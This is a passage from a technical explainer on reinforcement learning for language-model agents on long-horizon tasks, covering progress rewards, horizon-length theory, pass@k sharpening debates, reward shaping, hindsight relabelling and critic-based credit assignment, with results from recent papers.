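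Simply counting the points reached would misspecify the reward, because an agent that reached nine of ten points and then gave a wrong answer would score higher than one that took a shortcut through only three and answered correctly. The method therefore treats a point as reached once the agent has reached everything that depends on it, and a correct final answer earns all the points. Only rollouts that solve the problem then earn the maximum total. If some policy can solve the problem every time, the same policies are best under this reward and the outcome reward.

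The first experiments used two tasks of adjustable length. In one, the agent solves a series of arithmetic puzzles, combining four numbers to hit a target in each, and gets the outcome reward only if it solves them all. In the other, it performs a sequence of matrix operations, each applied to the result of the last. The agents were two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. On both tasks, the advantage of rewarding progress turn by turn grew with length, and it grew faster on the separate puzzles than on the chained matrix operations, as the theorem predicts.

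These tasks come with a natural division into turns and an exact check on each one. GSM-Infinite, a generator of word problems with adjustable length, has only a final answer to check. After training the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 400 million tokens for each problem length, Fu and colleagues measured these success rates:

| Training signal | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
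| None (untrained model) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Outcome reward | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Progress, one score per rollout | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Progress, scored by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

At 8 operations, the outcome reward did slightly better than scoring by segment. At 16, the outcome reward achieved almost nothing, while both kinds of progress reward still worked. At 24, only scoring by segment gave a clear gain. That gain nearly disappeared if the researchers left out the outcome reward they normally added to the progress reward (6.3 percent), or if they divided scores by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO normally does (7.1 percent).

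The hardest test used 382 mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all 16 attempts. In one version, training rollouts stopped at 4,096 tokens, so short that the untrained model had a measured pass rate of zero. The researchers evaluated the trained models with 16,384 tokens per attempt. GRPO with an outcome reward left the pass rate at 0.4 percent and pass@8 at 2.3 percent, the same as before training. Progressive point matching raised them to 3.5 and 14.8 percent, while the best competing method reached 1.2 and 6.3 percent. This difference arose because around 95 percent of rollouts produced an update with progress rewards, compared with 0.2 percent without them.

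A model that passes only 3.5 percent of the time can now learn from outcome rewards on problems where it previously had no successes to reinforce. The method had little advantage on an easier collection, where the untrained model already solved 42 percent of the held-out problems. It reached 45.9 percent, and GRPO reached 44.1. Fu and colleagues note that their models were small and that they didn't test longer work such as agentic coding. The method also needs a reference solution for every task, and a stronger model wrote these for the mathematics experiments.

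### Changing only the length

Real tasks that take more steps are usually harder in other ways, so comparing short and long ones doesn't isolate the effect of length. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks with identical decision rules and reasoning that differed only in how many actions a solution required. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, with further tests on a 4-billion-parameter model, according to the *horizon length* entry in labindex, an online index of AI papers. One task was 9-by-9 Sudoku, where the number of empty cells set the length.

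Increasing task length alone made training severely unstable and eventually caused it to collapse. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding successful attempts and to poor credit assignment. The lay summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes two remedies. One lets the agent use larger actions that combine several steps, and the other divides the goal into subgoals. Both made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation.

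Bundling is the more informative remedy because it reduces the number of separate decisions without changing the puzzle. labindex also reports that runs eventually collapsed when the researchers artificially lengthened the horizon again during training. These results make it hard to blame the failures on the puzzles' content. Models trained with shorter horizons could often handle longer versions without further training, so an agent doesn't necessarily need to practise at the full length it will face.

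Zheng and colleagues also used Sudoku, with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells and a reward only for completing the board. They compared GRPO and PPO with *evolution strategies*, a method that adds random noise to all the model's parameters before a rollout, then shifts the parameters toward the noise that earned higher rewards. The same random change applies throughout a rollout, so the method doesn't have to divide credit among turns. With a 4-billion-parameter model and the same amount of computation, evolution strategies were competitive with reinforcement learning at 5 and 10 empty cells. At 15, their success rate was 12.5 percentage points higher than the best GRPO run's.

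That gap amounts to about four puzzles in a test set of 32, so it is modest evidence for the variance argument. Evolution strategies don't help with the rarity of success. If every perturbed copy of the model fails, all the rewards are equal and there is again nothing to learn from.

### Less than one bit per rollout

Another way to measure how task length weakens the training signal is to count the information in the training data. Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with pretraining this way in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, the model predicts a token and then sees the correct one. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining.

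A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit per rollout. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a typical rollout length for the reasoning models of early 2025, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents working on software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses a million tokens per rollout, or less than 0.000001 bits per token. Pretraining provides about 30,000 times as much information per token as the first case and 3 million times as much as the second. Overall, Ord estimates that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

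These figures assume the full bit. At a pass rate of 0.1 percent, the gap is nearly 100 times wider still.

Ord cautions that these numbers are upper limits, and a model may learn less than the limit in either kind of training. Ord also notes that graded rewards could provide more than 1 bit per rollout, though perhaps only a few more useful bits. The bits also differ in value. Much of the information in pretraining is about as trivial as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, whereas the result of a task is always relevant to that task.

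*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) argues that a demonstration contains many bits, but nothing in it marks which features made the answer correct. Supervised fine-tuning therefore trains the model to reproduce all of them, including the phrasing. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question and the reward marks the good ones. Features that help appear more often in rewarded answers, so their effect adds up over repeated sampling. Irrelevant features appear about equally often in rewarded and unrewarded answers, so their effect cancels out.

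If reinforcement learning needs to store so little, it should work with a tiny update. Morris and colleagues froze a model with 7 billion parameters and trained only 13 new numbers, occupying 26 bytes. Fixed random matrices turned these numbers into small adjustments throughout the network. Training them with GRPO brought the model to 91 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, compared with 83 percent for supervised fine-tuning.

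The size of the improvement on GSM8K is unclear because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76 percent in the text and 88.2 percent in a table. The averages over six mathematics benchmarks are more convincing. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.3 percent before training, 50.1 percent with 13 trained numbers and 55.2 percent when GRPO could change all its parameters. The 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, therefore produced about two thirds of the gain from training every parameter.

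DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a similar example on a larger scale. Its 5.3 million practice attempts yielded at most 5.3 million bits of right-or-wrong information, about two thirds of a megabyte, yet its competition score rose fivefold. A few bits can change a model's behaviour a great deal when the model can already do most of what the task requires. Morris and colleagues mention evidence that Qwen models may have been pretrained on similar problems.

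None of this reduces the compute needed to obtain each bit. Irrelevant features cancel out only when the model samples many answers to the same question. This is easy when an answer is a page of arithmetic that is often right, but it takes a lot of compute when a rollout lasts two hours and contains hundreds of choices, most of which vary between attempts for no good reason. Ord's comparison is a poor measure of how much reinforcement learning can achieve in total, but it is useful for showing how the compute required rises with the length of a rollout.

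### Whether length itself is the obstacle

Some theoretical work seems to contradict this. In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Wang, Du, Yang and Kakade showed that in one sense it is not. They considered environments with a fixed, finite set of states and actions, and scaled the rewards so that an episode's total never exceeds 1. They proved that an algorithm can then find a nearly optimal policy in a number of episodes that grows only with the logarithm of the horizon, which triples when the horizon goes from 10 steps to 1,000.

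Unlike GRPO, the algorithm in the proof uses the transitions it has observed to evaluate many policies, including ones it hasn't run, so it learns about the environment even from an episode without any reward. The gap between systematic and random search in deep sea shows how much searching this can save. GRPO discards everything the agent saw when all the rollouts in a group fail.

The result is also useful only when the number of states is small, because the number of episodes it allows for still grows with the number of states. When there are few states, an agent on a long task keeps returning to the same ones and can reuse what it learned there. A software agent's state is the record of everything it has done and seen so far, and that record almost never repeats. With only two options at each of 40 steps, there are about a trillion possible records. The theorem remains true for such an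 agent, but the number of episodes it guarantees is far too large to be useful.

*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) examines which property of a task predicts whether the usual algorithms will learn it. The study compared 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks. PPO and DQN tended to succeed where the action that gives the highest average return when the agent plays randomly afterwards is also the optimal action. In such tasks, an agent can improve by trying each available action, playing randomly afterwards, and comparing the returns.

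The *effective horizon* generalises this idea. Imagine an agent that tries every sequence of k actions from its current state, finishes each attempt with random play, and repeats this m times per sequence. It takes the first action of the sequence with the best average result, then does the same from the next state. With A possible actions and T steps in the task, this requires

$$T \cdot A^{k} \cdot m = T \cdot A^{H_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad H_{\text{eff}} = k + \log_A m$$

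rollouts, where k and m are the smallest values that reliably identify the best actions. The cost is exponential in the effective horizon but only proportional to the actual length T.

For example, take a 100-step task with two actions, where the agent can find the better action by looking one step ahead and trying 32 random continuations of each action. The effective horizon is 1 + log₂ 32 = 6, and the agent needs 6,400 rollouts. Guessing the right sequence of 100 actions would take about 10³⁰ attempts. In a deep sea grid of depth 20, however, random play after a correct first step reaches the prize only once in 2¹⁹ attempts. The agent needs about that many continuations of each action to tell which is better, so the effective horizon is about 20, the full length of the task. A long game with frequent informative rewards can therefore be easier to learn than a short one with a single hidden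 prize.

The same measure also helps predict what happens when a pretrained policy replaces random play. Suppose a coding model fixes a bug 60 percent of the time once it has located it, and 20 percent of the time otherwise. About ten rollouts from each starting point are enough to show that locating the bug was valuable. If the model almost never fixes the bug from either starting point, the comparison fails for the same reason as in deep sea. The comparison also requires developers to restore the same half-finished state repeatedly, which they can do with a container but not with a customer's live system.

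The exponential results of Fu and colleagues therefore apply when three conditions hold together: the policy often fails at individual parts, it is rewarded only for getting all of them right, and the algorithm learns nothing from failures. Changing any of these conditions can remove the exponential growth in the training required without making the task shorter. *Bootstrapping LLMs to Reason over Longer Horizons via Reinforcement Learning* proves, in a simplified model, that training on gradually longer problems is as efficient as rewarding every step, even though the final problems are full length and only their outcome is rewarded.

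For the same reason, a task's duration is a poor guide to how much compute an agent will need to learn it. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, from the research group Epoch, examines the idea that training compute rises in proportion to the length of a task's feedback loops. On that view, learning to run a company could take up to 100 million times as much compute as learning to balance a pole. The paper tentatively concludes that the idea is of little use for quantitative predictions, because developers can do most of the training on shorter tasks and nobody knows how to measure the relevant length accurately. Someone learning to run a company, for example, gets much of the useful feedback long before the annual results.

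Even in favourable cases, longer rollouts take more computation and add noise to each update. Both effects grow roughly in proportion to length, and developers can offset them with more hardware. But the number of attempts needed for one success can grow exponentially with length, depending on how reliable the agent already is at each part of the task.

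## What pretraining supplies, and whether reinforcement learning can go beyond it

A language model can do many parts of a task reliably before reinforcement learning begins. DQN had to reach the key in *Montezuma's Revenge* by pressing buttons at random, but a base model that has read many bug reports and patches opens plausible files and writes commands that run and code that parses. Most of its attempts at the date bug may still fail, but some come close to a correct patch and a few may pass.

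If a pretrained model gives each correct token of a twenty-token command a probability of 80 percent, it types the whole command about once in 87 attempts, compared with once in 10¹⁰⁰ for random typing. GRPO's exploration method is no more sophisticated than DQN's, since it only samples from the current policy. Pretraining made this kind of exploration workable by making correct commands much more likely to be sampled.

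### Coverage

*Coverage* is how much probability the starting model already gives to successful rollouts. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with a coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is a task, y is a complete response, π_ref is the starting model and π* is the best policy. A large coefficient means poor coverage. If the best policy always writes a patch that the starting model writes once in 10,000 attempts, the coefficient is 10,000. The starting model also needs roughly that many attempts to produce the patch by chance.

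The best policy here is the one that maximizes average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, weighted by β as in GRPO. Suppose one response earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and β is 0.1. If the starting model writes the good response once in a thousand attempts, the best policy writes it 96 percent of the time. If the starting model writes it once in a million attempts, the best policy writes it only 2 percent of the time, because raising that share would add more penalty than reward.

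Foster and colleagues measure two quantities separately: how many responses an algorithm has to grade, and how many it has to generate. The first measures data efficiency and the second stands in for computing time. A standard method that only samples from its current policy can need about as many graded responses as the coverage coefficient. For XPO, an existing algorithm designed to seek out informative responses, the number depends on d, the number of features that describe a response, and not on coverage. But nobody knows how to carry out XPO's optimisation step efficiently.

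Their Theorem 2.1 shows that some such computing cost is unavoidable. In the worst case, an algorithm must either grade at least an eighth of all possible responses or generate a number of samples at least proportional to

$$\min\left\{ e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C^* \right\}$$

where C* is the largest coverage coefficient that the problem allows. The proof hides a single good response among a great many others. An algorithm can keep sampling from the starting model until the response turns up, which takes about C* samples. Or it can try one setting of the parameters after another until it hits on one that makes the response likely, which takes a number of samples exponential in d. A few well-chosen grades would be enough to learn from, but the algorithm first has to generate something worth grading.

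Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to this limit. It generates many responses but grades a response only when it differs enough from those already graded. This would save little for an agent that fixes bugs, because generating a sample means running a rollout of up to two hours, while grading it only means running the tests. The number of samples generated, which the theorem bounds, therefore matters most to developers of such agents.

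The theorem covers a simple kind of policy, similar to a neural network with only its last layer trained. It also assumes a worst case, in which only the complete hidden response gives a useful clue. Under an additional assumption about the best policy, an algorithm that explores one step at a time needs good coverage only of individual steps. On a 20-step task where the model makes the right choice half the time at each step, the coefficient is about a million for the whole sequence and 2 for a single step.

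### Pass@k curves that cross

Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning takes a model beyond what it could already do. *Sharpening* means that training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged or lower at large k. If training also raises pass@k at large k, it has expanded what the model can do.

The best-known case for sharpening comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.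 In one run, the share of problems solved in a single attempt rose during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

An example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent, and training raises A to 90 percent but lowers B to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 11 to 45 percent, while average pass@128 falls from 96 to 50 percent. This can happen because most of the rewards come from A, and the updates that favour the approach needed for A also change the parameters that B depends on.

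A model can also reach a correct numerical answer through faulty reasoning, and more attempts make this more likely. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. The base model had solved 25 GSM8K word problems that it got right less than 5 percent of the time, and for 24 of them, at least one solution had sound reasoning. The trained model's figure was 23 out of 25. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

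Verma found the same pattern in 2026 with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. The pass@64 scores match 20/30 and 19/30, so if the test had 30 problems, the drop was a single problem.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model that always chose its most likely next token, and found 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When they sampled the model from before reinforcement learning 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once.

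The starting model already solved these problems in 23.5 percent of attempts, so they were not hard for it. The test shows that scoring a single answer per problem can make an existing ability look new, but it can't show what happens on problems the starting model almost never solves.

In a related model, Du and colleagues found that a short period of training mostly strengthened internal features linked to formatting, such as step breaks and the markers around an answer. When they strengthened those features directly in the model from before this training, its accuracy rose from 5.0 to 19.2 percent when answers had to be in the right format to count, compared with 17.5 percent for reinforcement learning. Another 2,000 training steps improved the reasoning somewhat, raising accuracy with formatting ignored from 30.0 to 40.8 percent.

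### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's output distribution, sharpening that distribution directly should give the same gains. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tried this. Its method aims to sample each response y with probability proportional to p(y)^α, where p(y) is the response's probability under the base model. With α = 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. The method repeatedly rewrites a response from a random point onward and tends to keep the more probable version. Without grading or further training, it came close to GRPO on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and beat it on a programming test that the GRPO model had not been trained for.

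The result did not hold on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, applied the same sampler to AIME, an American mathematics competition, and found no consistent gain over always choosing the most likely token. The limit of 8,192 tokens per response may be part of the reason, since the sampler nearly doubled the share of responses that reached no final answer. On MATH-500 the sampler did help, but the trained models still scored about 8 to 12 points higher.

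Zhang and colleagues also had a 4-billion-parameter base model generate responses, but replaced its next token with the trained model's wherever the two differed, which was at about 4 percent of positions. On 120 AIME problems, pass@1 was 10.0 percent for the base model, 19.3 percent for the trained model and 18.4 percent for the combination. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model did, was enough to raise its score to 13.2 percent.

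Reinforcement learning had therefore changed few of the model's choices, but the changed choices were not simply the ones the base model already favoured. When the researchers used the same opening word and inserted the base model's preferred token at the points of disagreement, the score reached only 14.7 percent.

### From no solutions to nearly all

The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than sharpen abilities a model already has comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduces DELTA, a set of programming puzzles built to test whether a model can learn something it couldn't do before. One part is based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could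 have seen the solutions in pretraining. The language has only two kinds of working part, one that reads and removes colour from the front of the tape and one that adds colour to the end.

In the HAS puzzle family, the factory must accept every robot whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles and scored 0 percent at pass@128. None of the 12,800 attempts produced a complete solution, so the average pass rate was very probably below 0.03 percent.

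GRPO did not improve the model when it rewarded only complete solutions, because every program in every group failed. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed. The model learned to pass some of the tests, but it stopped improving after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing all of them.

Sun and colleagues then took a checkpoint from that run and switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The rate of complete solutions stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly, and the model went on to solve essentially the whole family. They call this *grokking*, meaning sudden improvement after a long period with little visible progress.

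The 450 steps gave the model more to learn from than it might appear. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts per puzzle, or 768 attempts. Even at a success rate of 0.1 percent, the model would have found a solution in most steps, and each solution would have had a large effect on its group's scores. The first phase probably mattered because it raised the success rate from almost zero to a level where the second phase had successes to reinforce. The second phase still took roughly 350,000 attempts, which is practical for short programs but not for two-hour rollouts.

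Sun and colleagues tested how far learned skills carry over with a different set of tasks, BouncingSim. The model must write a program that simulates balls bouncing inside a polygon and gives their position at a certain time. It trained for 300 steps on basic versions of six types of problem, such as a rotating container or added gravity. After training, its programs succeeded at these rates:

| Test problems | Complete solutions |
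| --- | --- |
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy tier (one step harder than training) | 50–75% |
| Medium tier | 15–50% |
| Hard tier | Single digits |
| Two trained skills combined | 60–70% |
| Qualitatively new motion, such as perfectly periodic paths | Near zero |

Before training, the model had almost never solved the combined problems. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining skills is relatively easy in code, because a program can join two simulation modules without needing a new idea. The periodic paths required a different approach, which the model did not learn from training on ordinary motion.

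DELTA tested transfer on BouncingSim, where the model already solved some of the basic problems before reinforcement learning. The results therefore don't show whether the skill learned on HAS, where the model initially solved none, would transfer in the same way.

### Search agents and a trillion parameters

Most of these experiments involve models that write a single answer. *KARL* (2026), from Databricks, trained an agent that searches a large collection of documents over many steps. One version learned to write biomedical reports, which graders scored by how many of the required facts they contained. *KARL* measured the best score among k attempts instead of pass@k. After three rounds of training, this score had risen for every k tested. The trained agent's best of two attempts beat the starting model's best of sixteen.

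The researchers trained a second version of the agent on questions that require identifying one entity from several clues. They left out questions that the starting model had solved in all or none of 16 attempts. After training, the agent solved 37.2 percent of the never-solved questions at least once in 16 new attempts.

*KARL* treats this as direct evidence of new capability, but 16 attempts are too few to support that. A model that solves a question 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of failing 16 times in a row, and a 56 percent chance of succeeding at least once in another 16 attempts without any training. Some of the 37.2 percent would therefore have moved anyway, and measuring how many would require a second set of attempts by the untrained model. The scores for the report-writing agent don't have this problem, because they cover all the questions. But they stop at 16 attempts,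 and the curves in Yue and colleagues' experiments often crossed only after more than 16.

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion parameters and tracked pass@1024 during early training. Pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They conclude that the model first discovers new ways of solving problems and then becomes more reliable at using them. If so, comparing only the start and end of a run can hide the first phase, and a study that begins with an already trained model may miss it.

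Tang and colleagues nevertheless describe the base model's knowledge as a rigid upper bound that reinforcement learning can't exceed. Their curve doesn't establish this, since the practice problems, the limit on response length or the algorithm could also have made pass@1024 level off.

### What a finite number of attempts can show

No finite number of failures can prove that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails a problem k times in a row, its true pass rate on that problem is probably below about 3/k, but it may not be zero. This limit is 2.3 percent after 128 failures and 0.3 percent after 1,024. Sampling settings also matter. Yue and colleagues excluded the least likely tokens at each step, as is common, so their procedure could never produce some responses that had a small but nonzero probability under the model.

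Chance also explains some of what a model seems to learn or forget during reinforcement learning. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO, with 256 attempts per problem on five mathematics tests. On average, the trained model solved 5.4 percent of problems that the base model had not, and failed to solve 6.3 percent that the base model had. But if a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, there is a 47 percent chance that only one of two sets of 256 attempts will include a correct solution.

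Successes become hard to interpret when k is large. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge the more general problem that random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution if k were astronomically large. They reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number.

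That reply makes the dispute about practical thresholds. AlphaZero began with random legal moves, so every game it later played had some tiny probability from the start. If an ability counts as new only when the starting model had no chance of showing it, AlphaZero's training only sharpened a random player, and no reinforcement learning could produce a new ability. A more useful definition counts an ability as new if the starting model would almost never show it in as many attempts as developers could practically run. On that definition, HAS is a much stronger case than the 29 GSM8K problems. *KARL*'s never-solved questions may include both kinds of case.

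### When new abilities appear

At first, the model had no successes on HAS to reinforce, and it learned to solve the task only after the researchers gave credit for partial solutions. Foster and colleagues' bound doesn't rule this out, because the tests gave the model clues, whereas the hidden response in their bound gives none. Once training has made a partial solution common, a complete one may no longer be rare. Learning then depends on the current policy's coverage of the next improvement, which can be far better than the base model's coverage of the complete solution.

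Partial credit doesn't always work this well. When Sun and colleagues used the same test-case rewards on PREPEND, another *Manufactoria* family, the share of tests passed rose a little and then stalled, and the model never produced a complete solution. They also tried replacing partial credit on HAS with practice on other puzzles. Practice on pattern-matching puzzles led to near-complete mastery of HAS, but practice on an equally difficult family, in which the factory compares colours as if they were binary numbers, did not. The model apparently needed the right component skills as well as a suitable level of difficulty.

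The mix of training problems also matters. When the model can already solve most of the problems some of the time, those problems supply most of the rewards, and improving on them raises pass@1. Sun and colleagues point out that a hard problem in a large mixed collection gets few attempts, and that progress on it is hard to see in the average score. They instead trained a model for hundreds of steps on one family of closely related puzzles.

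Supervised fine-tuning may be another factor. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning at different points during pretraining. When they applied it directly to the base model, both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K rose. When they first fine-tuned the model on one worked solution per problem, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They suggest that the demonstrations had narrowed the range of solutions the model would try.

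This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also started from base models without fine-tuning in their mathematics experiments, and their curves still crossed. The results may differ partly because Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts.

Their results do show how much reinforcement learning depends on pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning could raise pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2 to 18 percent, although some runs from these early checkpoints never improved. Base models with higher pass@k tended to have higher pass@k after training, so developers can use this measure, which takes little compute, as a check before they commit to a long run. On a harder set of problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning far more than quadrupling the model's size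 did.

A similar pattern appears in tasks with many steps. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) trained models in an artificial environment where the researchers controlled everything the models had seen. It found that further training was unnecessary under some conditions, worked under others, and could not work where the model lacked the basis for it. Models pretrained only on the individual skills could not combine them into long plans, but adding a small number of long examples enabled them to do so.

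## Partial credit, easier tasks first, and demonstrations

If an agent never completes a task, its developers need a learning signal other than the task's own reward. They can reward partial progress, as progressive point matching does, or treat a failed attempt as a success at something else. They can also start the agent on easier tasks, or have a stronger model show it what to do.

### Bonuses for progress

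*Reward shaping* means adding bonuses for progress to the task's own reward. The agent may then collect bonuses without ever finishing the task. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give a small example. A cyclist has to move along a row of four positions to a goal. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and the move into the goal gives 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move toward the goal, a move forward between positions gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so going forward and back again gives a net reward of 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal.

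In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist with a reward for riding toward the goal and no penalty for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

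$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a move back now loses 3. The bonuses around the loop cancel, and the loop costs 2, as it did before shaping. The same cancellation happens over a whole rollout of T steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

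All rollouts begin in the same state, s₀. If every possible final state has potential 0, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so they can't change how policies rank. Similarly, Klassen proves that shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus can change which policy is best in some environment.

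Because of the condition on final states, potential-based shaping helps language-model agents only if the algorithm credits steps separately. Suppose the potential in the date-bug task is the share of tests that pass. An attempt that ends with nine of ten tests passing must lose its 0.9 at the end, or the agent would still be rewarded for a partial fix. Every rollout then has the same total bonus, so the bonus has no effect on GRPO, which compares only totals. Sun and colleagues' test-case rewards gave GRPO different totals to compare because the model kept the credit for partly correct programs, but this also changed the goal.

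A good potential is also hard to find. The ideal Φ(s) is the return that the best policy would get from s, but a designer who knew that would already have solved the task. In a grid where moves succeed 80 percent of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated the number of steps remaining by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, but a half-finished bug investigation has no comparable distance to measure.

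### Relabelling failures

Hindsight experience replay, a 2017 method, keeps the agent's actions but changes the goal. If a robot is supposed to push a block to point A but pushes it to point B, the algorithm stores the attempt as a success at reaching B. Because the policy takes the goal as an input, practice at reaching many different points can eventually teach it to reach A.

*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) states that the method assumes a pass-or-fail reward for each goal and a known function that maps any state to the goal it achieves. Relabelling also makes the data *off-policy*. The agent chose its actions while aiming for A and might have chosen differently if aiming for B, so the basic policy gradient needs a correction.

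Relabelling is easy in arithmetic. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) replaces the target in the prompt with the answer the model actually reached. No formula can do this for a web task, so *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) uses language models. It first discards attempts with serious reasoning errors. For each remaining attempt, a language model writes a request that the attempt should satisfy, and a second, independently trained model has to agree that it does. In one example, an agent compares seven suppliers and picks one just above the price cap. The attempt fails, but the comparison is complete and correct, and it would satisfy a slightly different request.

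Relabelling 3,000 failed attempts cost $2.98. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, human raters judged 97.1 percent of the new labels correct. Ding then fine-tuned four models on the relabelled attempts. On 200 WebArena tasks not used to collect the data, the models scored 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points higher than models fine-tuned on successes alone. A control that used the same failures with their original goals scored 12 to 13 points lower than the relabelled version, so the improvement didn't come just from having more text.

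This was supervised fine-tuning on attempts by an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which had also produced 500 successes, so it doesn't show that an agent with no successes can start learning by relabelling its own failures. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims at that harder case in robotics, relabelling a policy's failures during reinforcement learning on a task it can't yet solve. In either setting, the new goals come only from outcomes the agent already reaches, so an agent that always edits the wrong file just gets more practice at doing that.

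### Estimating what each step contributed

A critic, such as PPO's second network, can credit each step with the resulting change in its prediction. Suppose it estimates the agent's chance of fixing the date bug at 30 percent before the agent opens the right file and 60 percent afterward. Opening the file then earns +0.3. If the needless edit at command 38 lowers the estimate from 80 to 20 percent, that edit gets −0.6, and the earlier commands keep their credit even though the attempt fails.

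Ordinary critics are poor at judging which action will turn out best in long tasks. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, took points partway through rollouts, sampled several possible next actions at each, and continued the rollout from every action to the end several times to see which did best. They then checked whether PPO's critic ranked the actions in the same order. For the third of steps farthest from the end, the critic's accuracy was close to chance.

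Their own method, SCALE, trains the critic to predict the probability of eventual success as well as the return. The credit for action t is

$$\hat{A}^S_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} \lambda^l\,(p_{t+l+1} - p_{t+l})$$

where p is the predicted probability of success before each action and the last p is the actual result. With λ = 0, an action gets credit only for the immediate change. With λ = 1, the sum collapses to the final result minus the prediction before the action. SCALE adds this credit to PPO's usual score, with a weight that falls to zero if the critic does no better than always predicting the average success rate.

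*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HCAPO, a method that assigns credit without a separate critic. It adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action it took. In theory, an action's credit depends on that probability divided by the action's probability without the outcome in the prompt. An action whose probability rises from 20 to 60 percent has a ratio of 3, while a routine action that stays at 90 percent has a ratio of 1.

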